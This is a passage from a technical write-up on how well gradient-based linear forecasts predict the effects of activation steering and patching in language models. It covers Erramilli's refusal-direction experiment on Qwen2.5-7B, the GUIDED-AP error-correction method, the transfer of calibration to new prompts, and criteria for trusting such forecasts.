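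The experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is closer to ordinary steering. Erramilli combined one direction from each of eight layers, each separating harmful from harmless prompts. The output measure was the log-probability of four ways to begin a refusal minus that of four ways to begin a compliant answer. Erramilli fitted the predictions at strengths 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them at 0.75, on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts.

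A model without interactions had an R² of 0.9829. Adding interactions for all 28 pairs raised R² only to 0.9835 and very slightly increased the average absolute error, so the simpler model was good enough. That model had 20 fitted parameters, so this was not a test of a single gain.

The edits may also have been too weak to be a hard test. The reported errors and R² values imply that the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If that is in the measure's log units, a typical edit changed the odds of refusing by only about 4 percent. The test strength was between the two fitted strengths, so the experiment does not show how well the model predicts the effects of stronger edits.

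### Learning each component's error

Correcting predictions with a gain assumes that the errors are proportional to the predictions, but Zhang and colleagues found two other patterns. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. A component also tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task. Their method, GUIDED-AP, uses each pattern to correct gradient estimates of patching effects.

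For a single prompt, the method has a budget of 256 exact measurements per layer:

1. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of the gradient estimate and divide them into eight groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the groups, and subtract each gradient estimate from the exact effect.
3. Add the median of these 64 errors to the estimate for every neuron not yet measured.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest gradient estimates, and use the exact effects for those.

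If the five measured errors are −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, correcting by the median adds 0.03 to the other estimates. Using the mean instead would add about 0.07, mostly because of the neuron with the 0.30 error.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with a baseline that uses the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, GUIDED-AP had 17 to 26 percent less error than the baseline. The reductions were 11 to 24 percent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 percent in Qwen3-32B.

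The uncorrected estimates already had small errors. In a comparison on 30 Gemma prompts per task, their total error was 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the total effect, and GUIDED-AP reduced this to 0.7 to 1.2 percent.

The sample must represent the unmeasured neurons. When the researchers instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, applying it to the others increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on two of Gemma's three tasks. Steering could have the same problem if only the most promising edits are tested and the results are used to correct all the others.

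Adding the same number to every estimate preserves their signed order, as a gain does, but can change their signs. For example, a shift of 0.04 turns estimates of 0.02 and −0.03 into 0.06 and 0.01. The first is still higher, but the second is now positive and no longer larger in absolute size. The exact measurements can also change the signed order, so they are the more useful part of the method for finding the best edit.

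### Reusing errors on new prompts

To estimate average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues corrected the gradient estimate separately for each attention head they had measured. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts and averaged the gradient estimate's errors for each measured head. They then added that average to the head's mean gradient estimate on 100 new groups, without using exact measurements from those groups. Heads without measurements kept their original estimates.

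| Task | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Names | +5% | +52% |

The correction transferred well to new prompts on factual recall, where the error fell by at least three quarters even though only 13 and 18 percent of heads had any measurements. It transferred badly on subject-verb agreement, where the improvements were not statistically reliable.

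An average correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.2, a correction of 0.3 leaves an error of 0.1, but a correction of 0.5 leaves 0.3. Zhang and colleagues think biased sampling caused the failure on Qwen2.5's name task. They measured a head on the prompts where its gradient estimate was among the largest, and its errors there may not have been typical.

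When this kind of correction works, it gives a more accurate estimate than averaging the same few measurements directly. Suppose a steering vector has an average linear prediction of 2.0 over 100 prompts. On five of them, the average prediction is 2.4 and the average measured effect is 1.9. The average error is −0.5, so the corrected estimate for all 100 prompts is 1.5, whereas averaging the five measurements gives 1.9. The corrected estimate is lower because it accounts for the gradient predicting larger effects on those five prompts than on the full set. In the patching experiments, averaging the exact effects directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as correcting the gradient.

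If a head's error is large but changes sign from prompt to prompt, its average error may be near zero. The correction then does nothing, even though the estimate for any one prompt can be far off. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted a model to predict the size of each head's error, and used it to decide which heads to measure exactly on each new prompt.

With 16 measurements per prompt on Qwen3-8B, this reduced the error by 12 percent on the name task but increased it by 20 percent on factual recall, compared with measuring the heads with the largest gradient estimates. Both methods had the same projected compute over 10,000 prompts. On factual recall, the heads with the largest estimates already tended to have the largest errors.

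Calibration saves computation overall only in a long analysis. Where the average correction helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration had used. Choosing measurements from past errors took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to reach that point at the smallest budget. For shorter analyses, using the time for more exact measurements worked better.

Curvature could also supply corrections, but it took longer to compute. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, although only the measurements ran in batches. None of these experiments tested steering vectors, so the break-even points may be very different for steering.

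### Criteria for using a gradient forecast

These criteria combine recommendations from the studies with conclusions from the arguments above.

1. Test at the intended strength. Erramilli recommends this, and the hidden Markov results support it, since the gradient's R² was 0.943 at size 5 and 0.818 at size 8.

2. Check the predictions on prompts and edits that played no part in fitting. Erramilli did both on Qwen. The edits used for calibration should also resemble the ones that will go unmeasured, as the failed median correction of Zhang and colleagues shows. If the final use combines several edits, the test should combine them too.

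3. Report the actual-to-linear ratio, sign agreement and rank agreement separately. This follows from the argument that a gain changes only the first. Erramilli makes a related recommendation in *ObserverBench*, which reports the accuracy of the predictions separately from the quality of the chosen action.

4. Measure the leading candidates exactly before choosing one. Kramár and colleagues recommend this for patching, and Zhang and colleagues spend three quarters of their single-prompt budget on it. How far down the list to go is a matter of judgement. A reasonable rule, which no study has tested, is to stop when the next calibrated prediction is below the best measured effect by more than the largest error seen on held-out edits.

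5. Refit the gain when the strength changes. Erramilli warns that it may depend on edit size, and the quadratic example shows by how much. Its ratio is 0.65 at strength 5 but 0.44 at strength 8. Reusing the gain of 0.65 would predict a change of 2.1 at strength 8, while the actual change is 1.4. By the same argument, a new layer or output measure also needs a new gain.
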